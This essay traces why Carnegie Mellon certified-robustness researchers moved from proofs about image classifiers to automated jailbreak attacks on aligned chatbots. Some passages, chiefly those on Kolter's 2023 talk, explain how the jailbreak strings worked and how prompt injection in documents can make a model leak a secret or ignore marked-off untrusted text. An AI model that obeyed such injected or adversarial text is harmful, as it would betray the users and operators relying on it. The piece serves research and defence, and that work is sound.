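# Why certified-robustness researchers at Carnegie Mellon turned to attacking aligned language models

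## What the Carnegie Mellon groups were proving before 2021

Certified-robustness research tries to prove that small changes to a machine-learning model's input cannot change its answer. Between about 2017 and 2021, two groups at Carnegie Mellon University, one around Zico Kolter and the other around Matt Fredrikson, published several of the field's best-known methods, nearly all of them for image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes). In July 2023 Kolter and Fredrikson published a paper together that described an automated attack that made chatbots comply with requests their developers had trained them to refuse. Slowing progress on proofs, the rise of language models, access to computing power and the departure of group members could each help explain the shift from proofs to attacks.

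### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier scores each class and reports the one with the highest score. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that altering a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice could make the network report a different class. In one set of demonstrations, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

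Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by running an optimization that searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. Random noise does far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after much fainter optimized changes. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, an effect researchers call transfer.

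An attacker allowed to change an image without limit could always win by repainting a cat as a dog, but the image should then be classified as a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the change with a norm, a mathematical notion of distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all the pixels at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

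For a fixed budget ε, a classifier F is locally robust at an input x if it gives every input within ε of x the same answer as x, that is, if F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The definition does not require the answer to be correct. No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie right beside the boundary between two classes, so researchers count how many images in a test set have the property.

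### Why defences without proofs kept failing

The obvious remedy is to build a defence, attack it, and publish it if the attack fails. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an influential early study, reported that as of 2014 no model had resisted these perturbations while keeping top accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers then proposed many defences, most of which did not last. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe the period as an arms race. A defence called distillation worked until two attackers found a way around it. One team argued that adversarial examples posed little danger to self-driving cars, since realistic changes of angle and scale would make them fail, and another team then built examples that survived such changes. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite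 relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, report that a defence that transformed each image before classifying it lasted five days.

The most damaging audit, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018), examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven depended on accidentally disrupting the gradient, which attacks normally use to work out how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. A jagged or random step in the defence makes the gradient useless, so the attack stalls and the defender mistakes this for robustness. For jagged steps, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as usual in the forward direction but substituted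 a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part.

Some defences did withstand attack. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. But that figure too reflects only one round of attacks, and a defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful method is enough to break the defence. Attacks were still improving in 2024, when *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* reported that crafting examples on a larger collection of networks raised the success rate against adversarially trained models by more than 20%.

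### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. It therefore covers attacks within that budget that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers therefore report both empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. If the attacks tried against it cause errors on 250 of those, it still gets 550 right, and its empirical robust accuracy is 55%. If a proof method certifies 350 of those 550, its certified accuracy is 35%. Nobody has found an attack or a proof for the other 200, so the true share of images that are both correctly classified and locally robust lies somewhere between 35% and 55%. Better attacks or tighter proofs would narrow that range.

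The gap between a network's measured performance under attack and its proven bound varies widely in practice. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a classifier whose error under the strongest attack they tried was 4.11%, and they proved that no attack within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could raise that error above 5.82%. Fredrikson's group later reported a CIFAR-10 network with 77.0% ordinary accuracy, 69.2% accuracy under attack and 58.4% certified accuracy.

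One could in principle close the gap by checking every possible change exactly. But exact certification of a deep network is NP-complete, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, so no known method avoids a steep rise in computing time as networks grow. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that earlier exact methods could take several hours or longer for one input on a network of about 100 hidden units. The practical alternative is a certifier that may fail to certify a robust image but must never certify one that isn't robust.

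### Two groups, three kinds of certificate

Kolter divided his time between Carnegie Mellon's computer science department and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, an industrial laboratory. He wrote his certificate papers with Eric Wong, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and others. In its profile *Zico Kolter*, the university credits him with developing the first methods for deep learning with guaranteed robustness. This description comes from his employer and is a little generous, since a Stanford group published a comparable method at the same time and an earlier paper had already handled two-layer networks. Fredrikson worked on guaranteed robustness with Klas Leino and Zifan Wang. The two groups' main certificate papers from these years have no author in common.

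**Convex relaxation** came first. Most networks of the time used ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The bend in each unit gives the set of outputs an attacker can reach from one image an irregular shape that is very hard to search. Wong and Kolter enclosed this set in a larger convex shape, one without dents, by replacing each bend with a triangle drawn around it. If no point in the larger shape favours a wrong class, no point in the true set does either, and the image is certified. Finding the worst point is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, but solving one for every image and every rival class would take far too long. Their main contribution was a faster way to bound the answer. Any valid solution to a linear program's "dual" problem bounds the original, and they obtained one from a single backward pass through a slightly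 modified copy of the network. This was fast enough to use during training, so they could train the network to have better provable guarantees. On MNIST, their method guaranteed an error of at most 5.82%, compared with 35% for the Stanford method. Training still took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, May 2018) extended the method to more modern architectures and made the computation grow in proportion to the number of hidden units instead of its square. The proven error on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 36.4%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but the method could not yet handle ImageNet, the benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

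**Randomized smoothing** avoids reasoning about the inside of the network at all. Take any classifier, add random noise to the picture many times over, classify each noisy copy, and report the class that wins the vote. Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this procedure. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, then no change smaller than

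R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in ℓ2 distance can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Take σ = 0.5 and a vote of 0.8 against 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. The reasoning behind the formula is that an attacker who changes the picture only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. After a shift of length d, the top class keeps a share of at least Φ(0.84 − d/σ), even for the least favourable classifier consistent with the original vote. That share falls to one half exactly when d reaches 0.42.

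Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, but the method worked on networks of any size, and at the time nobody had made another method work on ImageNet. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, they certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%.

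Fredrikson's group published its work on **Lipschitz-bounded networks** in February 2021. A Lipschitz bound K means that moving the input a distance d changes a score by at most K × d. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) bounds the largest stretch that each layer can apply and multiplies the results to get a bound for the whole network. Certifying a prediction then takes little more than subtraction. Suppose the top class scores 5, the runner-up scores 3, and both scores have K = 4. Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, about the one used for CIFAR-10, each score can change by at most 0.56, so the top class stays ahead by at least 4.44 to 3.56.

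Cohen and colleagues had noted two years earlier that bounds of this type tend to be very loose on expressive networks. This was true of networks trained in the usual way, and the bound for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was above ten million. Leino and colleagues brought the bound down to 15.8 by adding an extra output meaning "cannot certify" and penalizing the network in training whenever that output won. Certifying the entire CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, against more than ten hours for smoothing. Smoothing certified more images in two of their four comparisons and fewer in the other two, and its certificates hold only with high probability. In 2025, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* pointed out that nothing guarantees Leino and colleagues' bound is sound, because their procedure for measuring each layer's stretch gives only an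 estimate. It builds on the same approach but replaces that calculation with a verified one.

All three methods limit an attacker by how far the altered image can be from the original. Wong and Kolter acknowledged from the start that this leaves out some attacks. They cited specially made glasses that had fooled face recognition software and simple rotations that had fooled image classifiers, both of which change an image by more than a small distance.

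### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot begins as a language model, a network that estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on sample conversations and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If the samples show refusals of dangerous requests, and the judges prefer those refusals, a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of such a request. The 2023 paper calls the result an aligned language model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a forbidden answer out of it anyway. In work on image classifiers, this training would be called an empirical defence, because it comes with no proof that the refusal will survive a change of wording. Mangal and colleagues count jailbreaks among adversarial examples, alongside altered pictures and sound clips, because an attacker crafts all of them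 to make a model go wrong.

### Timeline, 2017 to July 2023

The dates for papers are those of first posting online.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2017 | Wong and Kolter post the convex relaxation method |
| February 2018 | Athalye and colleagues, at MIT and Berkeley, break seven of nine recent defences, one of them only in part |
| May 2018 | Wong and colleagues extend convex relaxation to larger networks |
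| February 2019 | Cohen and colleagues post their guarantee for randomized smoothing, with ImageNet results |
| February 2021 | Leino and colleagues post their Lipschitz-bounded networks |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | Kolter, Fredrikson and their co-authors publish the automated attack on aligned language models |

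## The reasons the researchers gave in papers, talks and interviews

None of the Carnegie Mellon researchers appears to have published an account of why they turned from certified robustness to attacking chatbots. A reader has to piece their reasons together from remarks they made for other purposes between July 2023 and June 2026. Several of them said that hardly anyone uses robust image classifiers, and Kolter argued that the spread of language models had made attacks matter more. In these papers, talks and interviews, none of them named access to computing power or the departure of group members as a reason for the change.

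The researchers' failure to mention practical factors, such as a graduating student or a shortage of graphics cards, is weak evidence that these played no part, because someone presenting an attack has little reason to bring them up. All of the remarks also date from after the attack existed, when the speakers were explaining finished work to a particular audience. By 2025 Kolter and Fredrikson also had a commercial interest as founders of Gray Swan, which sells security tests and protective software for language models.

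Most of the recorded reasons come from these two professors. Andy Zou, the first author of the attack paper, gave an invited workshop talk in 2023 called *Universal Jailbreaks*, but the public listing has no abstract. Eric Wong, who developed convex relaxation with Kolter, and Zifan Wang, who worked on Lipschitz-bounded networks with Fredrikson, seem to have given no personal account of the change.

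### July 2023: an open problem and a warning from computer vision

The first motive stated in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a technical problem that earlier research had not solved. Writing jailbreaks by hand took a lot of effort and gave brittle results. Attempts to find them by automatic search had mostly failed, and one team had reported that it could not produce reliable attacks that way. Two members of that team, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, joined the Carnegie Mellon researchers for the new paper. None of the four proposed causes quite covers this motive, although the problem could arise only once aligned language models existed.

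At the end of the introduction, Zou and colleagues ask what would follow if attacks on language models took the same course as attacks on image classifiers, which still succeed after years of work on defences. They write that the best defences are "almost never used in practice" because they take too much computing, make the model substantially worse at its ordinary task, and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. The defences they cite are adversarial training, randomized smoothing from Kolter's group and Lipschitz-bounded networks from Fredrikson's. Kolter, Fredrikson and Wang were admitting that their own methods had found almost no users, which is some reason to trust the claim.

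The complaint about heavy computation applies strongly to smoothing but much less to Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose certificates take almost no time to compute. All three defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and each protects only against changes within a set distance.

The passage explains the researchers' own move less well than it seems to. It gives reasons why companies ignored robust classifiers, but academics often keep working on methods that companies ignore. Zou and colleagues also wrote it as a warning to developers of language models. They describe fine-tuning a model to refuse as a repair made after the model can already generate harmful content, and they conclude that the history of vision defences favours "rigorous wholesale alternatives". The passage appears in the paper's December 2023 revision, so they may have written it a few months after the attack.

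The other statements from that summer add little. In his abstract for *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, at a 2023 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kolter described how the attack worked and said he would discuss what it meant for the future of robustness, but he gave no reason for the change of subject. In September he and Zou discussed their motivation on The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*. The published outline allots about three minutes to motivation and strategy and slightly less to a comparison with vision attacks, but it does not record what anyone said. Near the end it lists "Pursuing ideas based on interest and feasibility", which would be a more casual way to choose a project than a considered judgment about certificates. However, the conversation had by then moved on to Trockman's research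 on a different subject, so this topic may have nothing to do with the attack.

### October 2023: a defence of certificates

Three months after the attack appeared, Mangal and colleagues argued in a paper that certification was still worth pursuing. Its four lead authors included Klas Leino, the first author of the 2021 work on Lipschitz-bounded networks. Fredrikson and Wang, who had co-written the attack paper, were also authors, but Kolter was not.

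The researchers observe that developers deploy models that adversarial examples still fool, and that few developers adopt certified defences. They cite a conservative estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024, yet suggest that the problem, though interesting, may not matter enough in practice to deserve so much work. To answer this doubt, they ask why anyone should care about robustness, norm-bounded attacks and certificates.

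Mangal and colleagues justify robustness research partly on security grounds. They cite other researchers' work on printed T-shirts that fooled face recognition and patches that caused a vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They also cite the attack on ChatGPT, so Fredrikson and Wang were using their own attack to argue for research on defences.

They also argue that a lack of robustness reveals a deeper fault, using a thought experiment of Leino's. Two classifiers correctly label a photograph of a dog, but one relies on the tennis ball in the picture, so it also labels a cat with a tennis ball "dog". An adversarial example exposes the same kind of mistake, because a pattern that means nothing to a person changes the label. This is a good reason to study robustness even where nobody is attacking, but it supports any method of finding or fixing the fault, with or without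 a proof.

One objection is that larger models trained on more data will eventually become robust without special effort. Mangal and colleagues reply that more natural data may not help, because an attacker constructs inputs unlike anything in it, and that the largest models of the day were still vulnerable. On Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a podcast episode from June 2026, the Gray Swan founders discussed a chart comparing models' scores on a hard question-and-answer test with how often people managed to hijack them. They saw little or no correlation, and said models had become more robust because developers trained them for it. Their account supports what Mangal and colleagues had argued, though Gray Swan sells products that depend on it being true.

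Mangal and colleagues argue less convincingly that a more robust classifier makes a larger system safer, such as a vehicle that uses the classifier to see. They admit that researchers have hardly explored the question. They rely on two findings, that more accurate vision models allow stronger safety proofs for the whole system and that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are locally robust. The second finding is only a correlation, which could arise because networks tend to classify easy images both correctly and robustly. It does not show that making a network more robust would make it more accurate, and critics of robust training usually complain that it reduces accuracy.

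Critics say that the standard norm-bounded attack, which can change every pixel of an image but only slightly, makes the attacker both too weak and too strong. Real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes, and few of them can control every pixel that reaches the classifier. Mangal and colleagues mostly address the charge that the assumed attacker is too weak, pointing out that researchers have extended the same methods to other kinds of changes. For example, the rotated versions of a picture do not all lie within a small distance of the original, but researchers can describe each rotation by its angle and prove that no angle up to some limit changes the classifier's answer.

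They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images look alike to a person. A norm is at least a precise substitute. A second neural network could judge the likeness instead, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless.

The rotation example works because a single number describes the change, but there is no comparable measure for the ways someone can reword a request to a chatbot. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that some strings of gibberish used against text models do not fit the framework directly. Their point about precision is correct, but it only explains why researchers study norm-bounded attacks. It does not show that these are the attacks to worry about, so it does not answer the attack paper's criticism that defences cover too narrow a range of attacks.

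Certificates first attracted researchers because they offered an end to the cycle of defences and stronger attacks, and this remains their main benefit. Within the chosen perturbation budget, they end the cycle by definition. The drawbacks of the guarantee are harder to assess.

Mangal and colleagues prove that, for data whose classes lie far enough apart, a classifier exists that is accurate, robust and certifiable with little computation. They concede that such a classifier may be hard to learn and would need a larger network than robustness alone requires. Robustness may therefore not have to reduce accuracy, although many researchers believe it must. The theorem does not contradict the earlier claim by Zou and colleagues, which was about the defences people can actually build.

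Mangal and colleagues accept much of the criticism that certification takes too much computation. They consider certificates useful mainly for networks trained to be certified. Certifying other networks, even small ones, could take up to five minutes per input, and the best tools still left at least a fifth of the inputs undecided. They also want a system to check each prediction in use and withhold any it cannot certify. They say that smoothing and linear relaxation, which Kolter's group had developed, are too slow for this, but that Lipschitz-based certificates are fast enough.

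Even a fast check has drawbacks. If the CIFAR-10 network from Fredrikson's group withheld every answer it could not certify, the share of images it answered correctly would fall by about a quarter, from 77.0% to 58.4%. Mangal and colleagues also note that an attacker can exploit the check to make a system reject inputs, which makes the system less useful. These drawbacks partly explain why a company might prefer an ordinary classifier that is sometimes fooled.

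Fredrikson and Wang thus co-wrote a paper explaining why almost nobody used these defences and, three months later, another recommending more work on them. The positions are compatible, since the attack paper describes existing practice and the later one argues about what is possible. Co-authorship also doesn't show who wrote or fully believed a given sentence. But the overlap makes it hard to believe that Fredrikson's side of the collaboration had given up on certificates because progress had stopped. In the later paper, Mangal and colleagues claimed that the best certified accuracy from methods with deterministic guarantees had risen by more than 50% on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 within a few years. They also hoped to bring certificates to language models by building a Lipschitz-bounded version of the transformer, the type of network those models use.

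### December 2023: Kolter on being pulled back in

Kolter gave a more personal explanation in a talk dated 9 December 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023). He said he had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and had thought he was "finally out" before the subject pulled him back in. The line is a joke borrowed from a *Godfather* film, so it is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that Kolter first lost interest in adversarial examples, or at least meant to stop working on them, and that language models later gave him a reason to return. If so, the rise of language models explains why he took up attacks in 2023 but not why he had wanted to leave. He did not say when he thought he was out, but it cannot have been long before he returned, because the references in Mangal and colleagues' paper include a certificate paper from June 2022 with Kolter among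 its authors.

He may have wanted to leave because progress was slow. Later in the talk, he said that nobody knew what could be done about the attacks. He added that researchers had been trying to fix the same problem in computer vision for ten years, that he had worked on it extensively himself, and that he was "quite confident" they had not made much progress. None of the researchers came closer than this to naming slow progress as a cause.

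Kolter then explained what he meant by failure. Defences existed, but adding them reduced a model's performance so much that "no one makes that trade-off". He was judging progress by whether anyone would use the defences. Certified accuracy can improve every year without that happening, so his verdict does not conflict with the rising numbers that Mangal and colleagues reported. The defences he listed were filters, paraphrasing the user's request and adversarial training, and he never mentioned certificates.

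Kolter gave an example of the same trade-off in language models. About two months earlier, the attack had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then refuse to continue. He guessed that OpenAI had added a second model to check the output, then removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he said he could not confirm this. He concluded that defence is partly a matter of economics and is probably not worth the cost for an ordinary chatbot.

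Kolter spent much of the talk explaining why anyone should care about the attack. He had just used a string of odd words to make ChatGPT explain how to hotwire a car, and he admitted that this did little harm, since such instructions are easy to find online. He argued that the danger came from developers building language models into larger systems that read text from strangers. For example, if a company gives a model access to a secret and uses it to summarize documents, an attacker can hide an instruction in one of the documents telling the model to reveal the secret, which is called prompt injection. Developers can mark off the untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it, but Kolter said that an automatically generated string could make the model act as if the marked section had ended. On the day Meta released Llama Guard, a model for detecting unsafe content,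 his group also found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe.

This is the clearest statement that the spread of language models made attacks worth studying. He and his co-authors had given a somewhat different reason in the attack paper, where they were concerned about chatbots producing objectionable content. By December he was playing down that concern and emphasizing prompt injection instead. He may have held both views from the start, or he may have found the stronger argument after people asked why the attack mattered. Either way, the talk is better evidence of why he continued the work than of why he began it.

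He also mentioned that he had worked a lot on discrete optimization, the mathematics of choosing among separate options such as words. Automated jailbreaking is a problem of this type. He did not present this as a motive, but it helps explain why an open problem in language models appealed to someone who had previously worked on proofs about images.

### 2025: "a ton of progress" and a harder problem

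Fourteen months later, Kolter (2025) sounded far more hopeful in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*. The transcript does not label its speakers, but the passage answers a question put to an OpenAI board member and refers to Gray Swan, so the words are almost certainly his. He said that researchers did not yet know how to fix prompt injection, but he thought that Gray Swan and others had made "a ton of progress in robustness", and he pointed to recent results from the AI company Anthropic. Kolter (2025) also wrote in the abstract of an invited conference talk that year, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, that several lines of work were making progress, including methods for resisting jailbreaks.

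His 2023 verdict was about image classifiers, and the later one is about language models and defences that come without a proof, so he was not withdrawing the first. But by then he was also a founder of Gray Swan, which, he explained in the same conversation, sold robustness products to businesses and testing services to the large AI laboratories. A founder has good reason to tell people that a problem is serious enough to need his company and that the company is making progress. His optimism may be justified, but it is weaker evidence of why he changed subject than his discouraged remarks in 2023, when he was not promoting a company.

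Outside Carnegie Mellon, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic about the same shift in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The four authors include Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break the image defences in 2018 and co-written the 2023 attack paper. They argue that the field moved to language models before it had solved its simplest problem, resistance to small changes in an image, and that the new problems are worse in three ways.

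Attacks on chatbots are harder to define than attacks on images. An attack on an image has to stay within a perturbation budget, but a chatbot should refuse to give harmful instructions no matter what the request looks like, so there is no natural limit to place on the attacker. It is also unclear what should count as harm, or even as an attack, since a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful sentence has shown nothing new.

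The problems are harder to solve because an attacker's program cannot adjust words by tiny amounts, as it can with pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automatic methods at finding the worst inputs, so defenders have no dependable way to test their work. They see little hope for principled defences because no one has formally stated what such a defence must guarantee. Current approaches are training against known attacks, filtering, and randomly altering the input, and none provides formally measurable security.

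Evaluation is also harder for chatbots than for image classifiers, where researchers can count wrong labels. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be vulnerable to the same attack. A defender could build the judge into the defence and reject every answer it rates as harmful, which would earn a perfect score without making the system safe. Companies also change their commercial models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

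Rando and colleagues acknowledge some opposing views. One is that the new problems may be messier because they are real, whereas small changes to pixels were always something of an academic exercise. Another is that stopping a chatbot from doing one forbidden thing may be simpler in principle than making a classifier right about every image. Both points have some merit, and the first resembles what Kolter had said about language models inside larger systems. Kolter and Rando's group differ partly in what they would accept as progress. Kolter was describing models that had become harder to break in practice, while Rando and colleagues want security that someone can define and measure.

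If the new problems are harder, as Rando and colleagues argue, slow progress on the old problem cannot by itself explain the move, because a researcher looking only for faster progress would have picked something easier. The researchers must also have had a strong reason to care about language models. Rando and colleagues also describe a shift across the whole field. The departure of particular people from two groups in Pittsburgh could not have caused that shift, though it might have affected when and how those two groups joined in.

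### June 2026: founders looking back

By the time of the Latent Space interview, Fredrikson was chief executive of Gray Swan. He said the company grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon on new vulnerabilities in deep learning systems, ways to test for them and ways to make models more robust. The transcript mislabels some of the host's lines as the guests', so a remark is safe to attribute only where its content identifies the speaker. In this case the speaker refers to "Zico and I", so he must be Fredrikson.

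In this account, certificates and jailbreaks both belong to one long study of how neural networks fail, so there was no turn to explain. That is fair at a very general level, and Mangal and colleagues had also treated the two as related. But it leaves out the change from proving that attacks cannot succeed to finding successful ones. The account is also convenient for a security company, because it presents every earlier paper as preparation for the product.

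One of Gray Swan's founders said on Latent Space that provably removing the risk of prompt injection was a good goal but, like bug-free software, probably out of reach, at least for now. People use imperfect software productively, he said, and could do the same with AI. Gray Swan therefore aimed for a better balance between security and usefulness. Kolter had made a similar point in 2023 about defences that nobody would accept because they hurt performance, although by the time of the interview the company was selling a filter that it said offered the better balance.

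The transcript also attributes to Fredrikson a comment about his work before AI, and the content fits him. He had written software whose security a program could check by formal proof. Few companies ever used such methods, he said, because they were neither easy nor fun, and writing code that way could take 10 or 20 times as long as in an ordinary language. He and his co-authors had made nearly the same complaint about robust image classifiers, that users would not accept the drawbacks that came with the guarantee. He thought AI coding agents might change this for software, since an agent could do the tedious work of writing code that passes the proof checker while people gave it instructions in English.

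## Did certified accuracy stop improving?

Certified accuracy kept rising in most settings up to July 2023 and beyond, but stalled in a few demanding ones. In October 2023 Mangal and colleagues described "significant progress" in certification, from toy problems to full-size photographs. Two months later Kolter said that ten years of work on image classifiers had brought little progress, but he was asking the broader question of whether anyone would use the defences.

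A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its dataset, norm and perturbation budget, and deterministic guarantees need to be separated from the probabilistic ones that smoothing gives. The table lists three settings separately and gives a figure only for years with a new best result.

| Year | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 36/255, deterministic | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 0.5, smoothing |
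| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 21.8% | 52.0% | – |
| 2019 | 32.0% | 58.3% | 56% |
| 2020 | 33.4% | – | 57% |
| 2021 | 35.4% | 62.6% | – |
| 2022 | 40.4% | 67.1% | 71.1% |
| 2023 | 41.8% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| 2024 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | – | 78.3% | – |
| 2026 | – | 81.7% | – |

Each row is dated by the paper's conference or first posting, so some results are a few months older than the year shown. The dashes at the bottom of the first and third columns are weak evidence that progress stopped, because the first column comes from the field's public leaderboard, which lists nothing in that setting after 2024, and the third may be missing later smoothing results.

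The first column is much lower than the second because its budget is far larger. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about twelve times the 36/255 (about 0.14) allowed in the second column.

### A plateau at 8/255

The first series rose before it flattened. Wong and colleagues certified 21.8% in 2018, and interval bound propagation soon reached 32.0%. This method tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit in the network can take. These bounds are cruder than Wong and Kolter's triangles, but they take little enough computation to train larger networks. Its developers first posted the method in October 2018, so the rise came near the start of the series.

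After that, the certified accuracy of convex relaxation and related methods barely improved. Their best results were 33.4% in 2020, 35.0% in 2021, 35.1% in 2023 and 35.4% in 2024. Each layer adds some slack to the shape that encloses the outputs an attacker could cause, and the next layer starts from the enlarged shape. Training can keep the slack small, but only by restricting what the network learns.

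The step to 40% came from a different kind of network, in which each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored set of weights. A unit's output cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of its input values, so the bound for the whole network follows from its design. Networks of this type reached a certified accuracy of 35.4% in 2021 and 40.1% in 2022. A related network, SortNet, reached 40.4% later in 2022, and training it on additional computer-generated images raised this to 41.8% in 2023.

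In a 2025 talk, *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, Linyi Li described relaxation methods as "strongly constrained by compute" and best suited to networks with fewer than a million parameters. Li, who helped set up the leaderboard, called certified robustness almost solved on MNIST, good on CIFAR-10 and non-trivial on ImageNet. The slides for *SoK Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), his earlier survey with two colleagues, still listed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as "to be improved". But his "good" rating for CIFAR-10 refers to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the one in the table.

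### Certificates from other people's models

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to reach 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarially training the underlying classifier raised this to 56% the same year. Progress then slowed, and the best figure in early 2022 was 57%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71.1% certified accuracy that June in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Kolter co-wrote the paper with two others from Carnegie Mellon and three from Google. The team wrote that the method needed "no new technical ideas". They took two models that other people had trained, put one in front of the other, and applied Cohen and colleagues' guarantee unchanged.

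Smoothing requires a classifier to label very noisy pictures, which ordinary classifiers do badly. An earlier method, denoised smoothing, cleaned each noisy copy before classifying it, but its purpose-built cleaning network was weak, and the method reached only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues replaced that network with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Its training pictures have the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where x is the original picture and α falls as the noise increases. Dividing by √α leaves the original picture plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α. To match smoothing noise with standard deviation σ, they pick the training step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy picture by √α, and run the model once. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

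Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that this produced sharper pictures than a single step but made the classifier less accurate, because each step adds a little fresh noise and the model invents detail to replace what was lost. A single step gave a blurry picture that was mostly faithful to the original. They also tested why a diffusion model cleans images better than a purpose-built network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% accurate with one trained on the full range of noise levels.

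The gains were large only for small budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on ImageNet, the new method certified 54.3%, against 44.6% for the best earlier one. At 1.5 it certified 38.1% against 39.8%, and at 3.0 only 13.1% against 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues say they beat earlier smoothing methods up to a budget of 2, but their own table shows them already slightly behind at 1.5. A larger budget requires more noise, which may hide so much of the picture that the denoiser fills in an object from another class.

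Stagnation is clearer on CIFAR-10 at a large budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Carlini and colleagues list 39.6% as the best smoothing result from 2019 and 39.8% as the best from 2021. Their own best was 36.4%.

Work on ImageNet continued. DensePure, another diffusion-based method, reached a certified accuracy of 77.8% at a budget of 0.5 and 67.0% at 1.0. *DiffSmooth* (2023) claimed better results than the methods it was compared with. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reported that adapting the denoising to each image can raise both certified and ordinary accuracy.

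### A deterministic certificate for ImageNet

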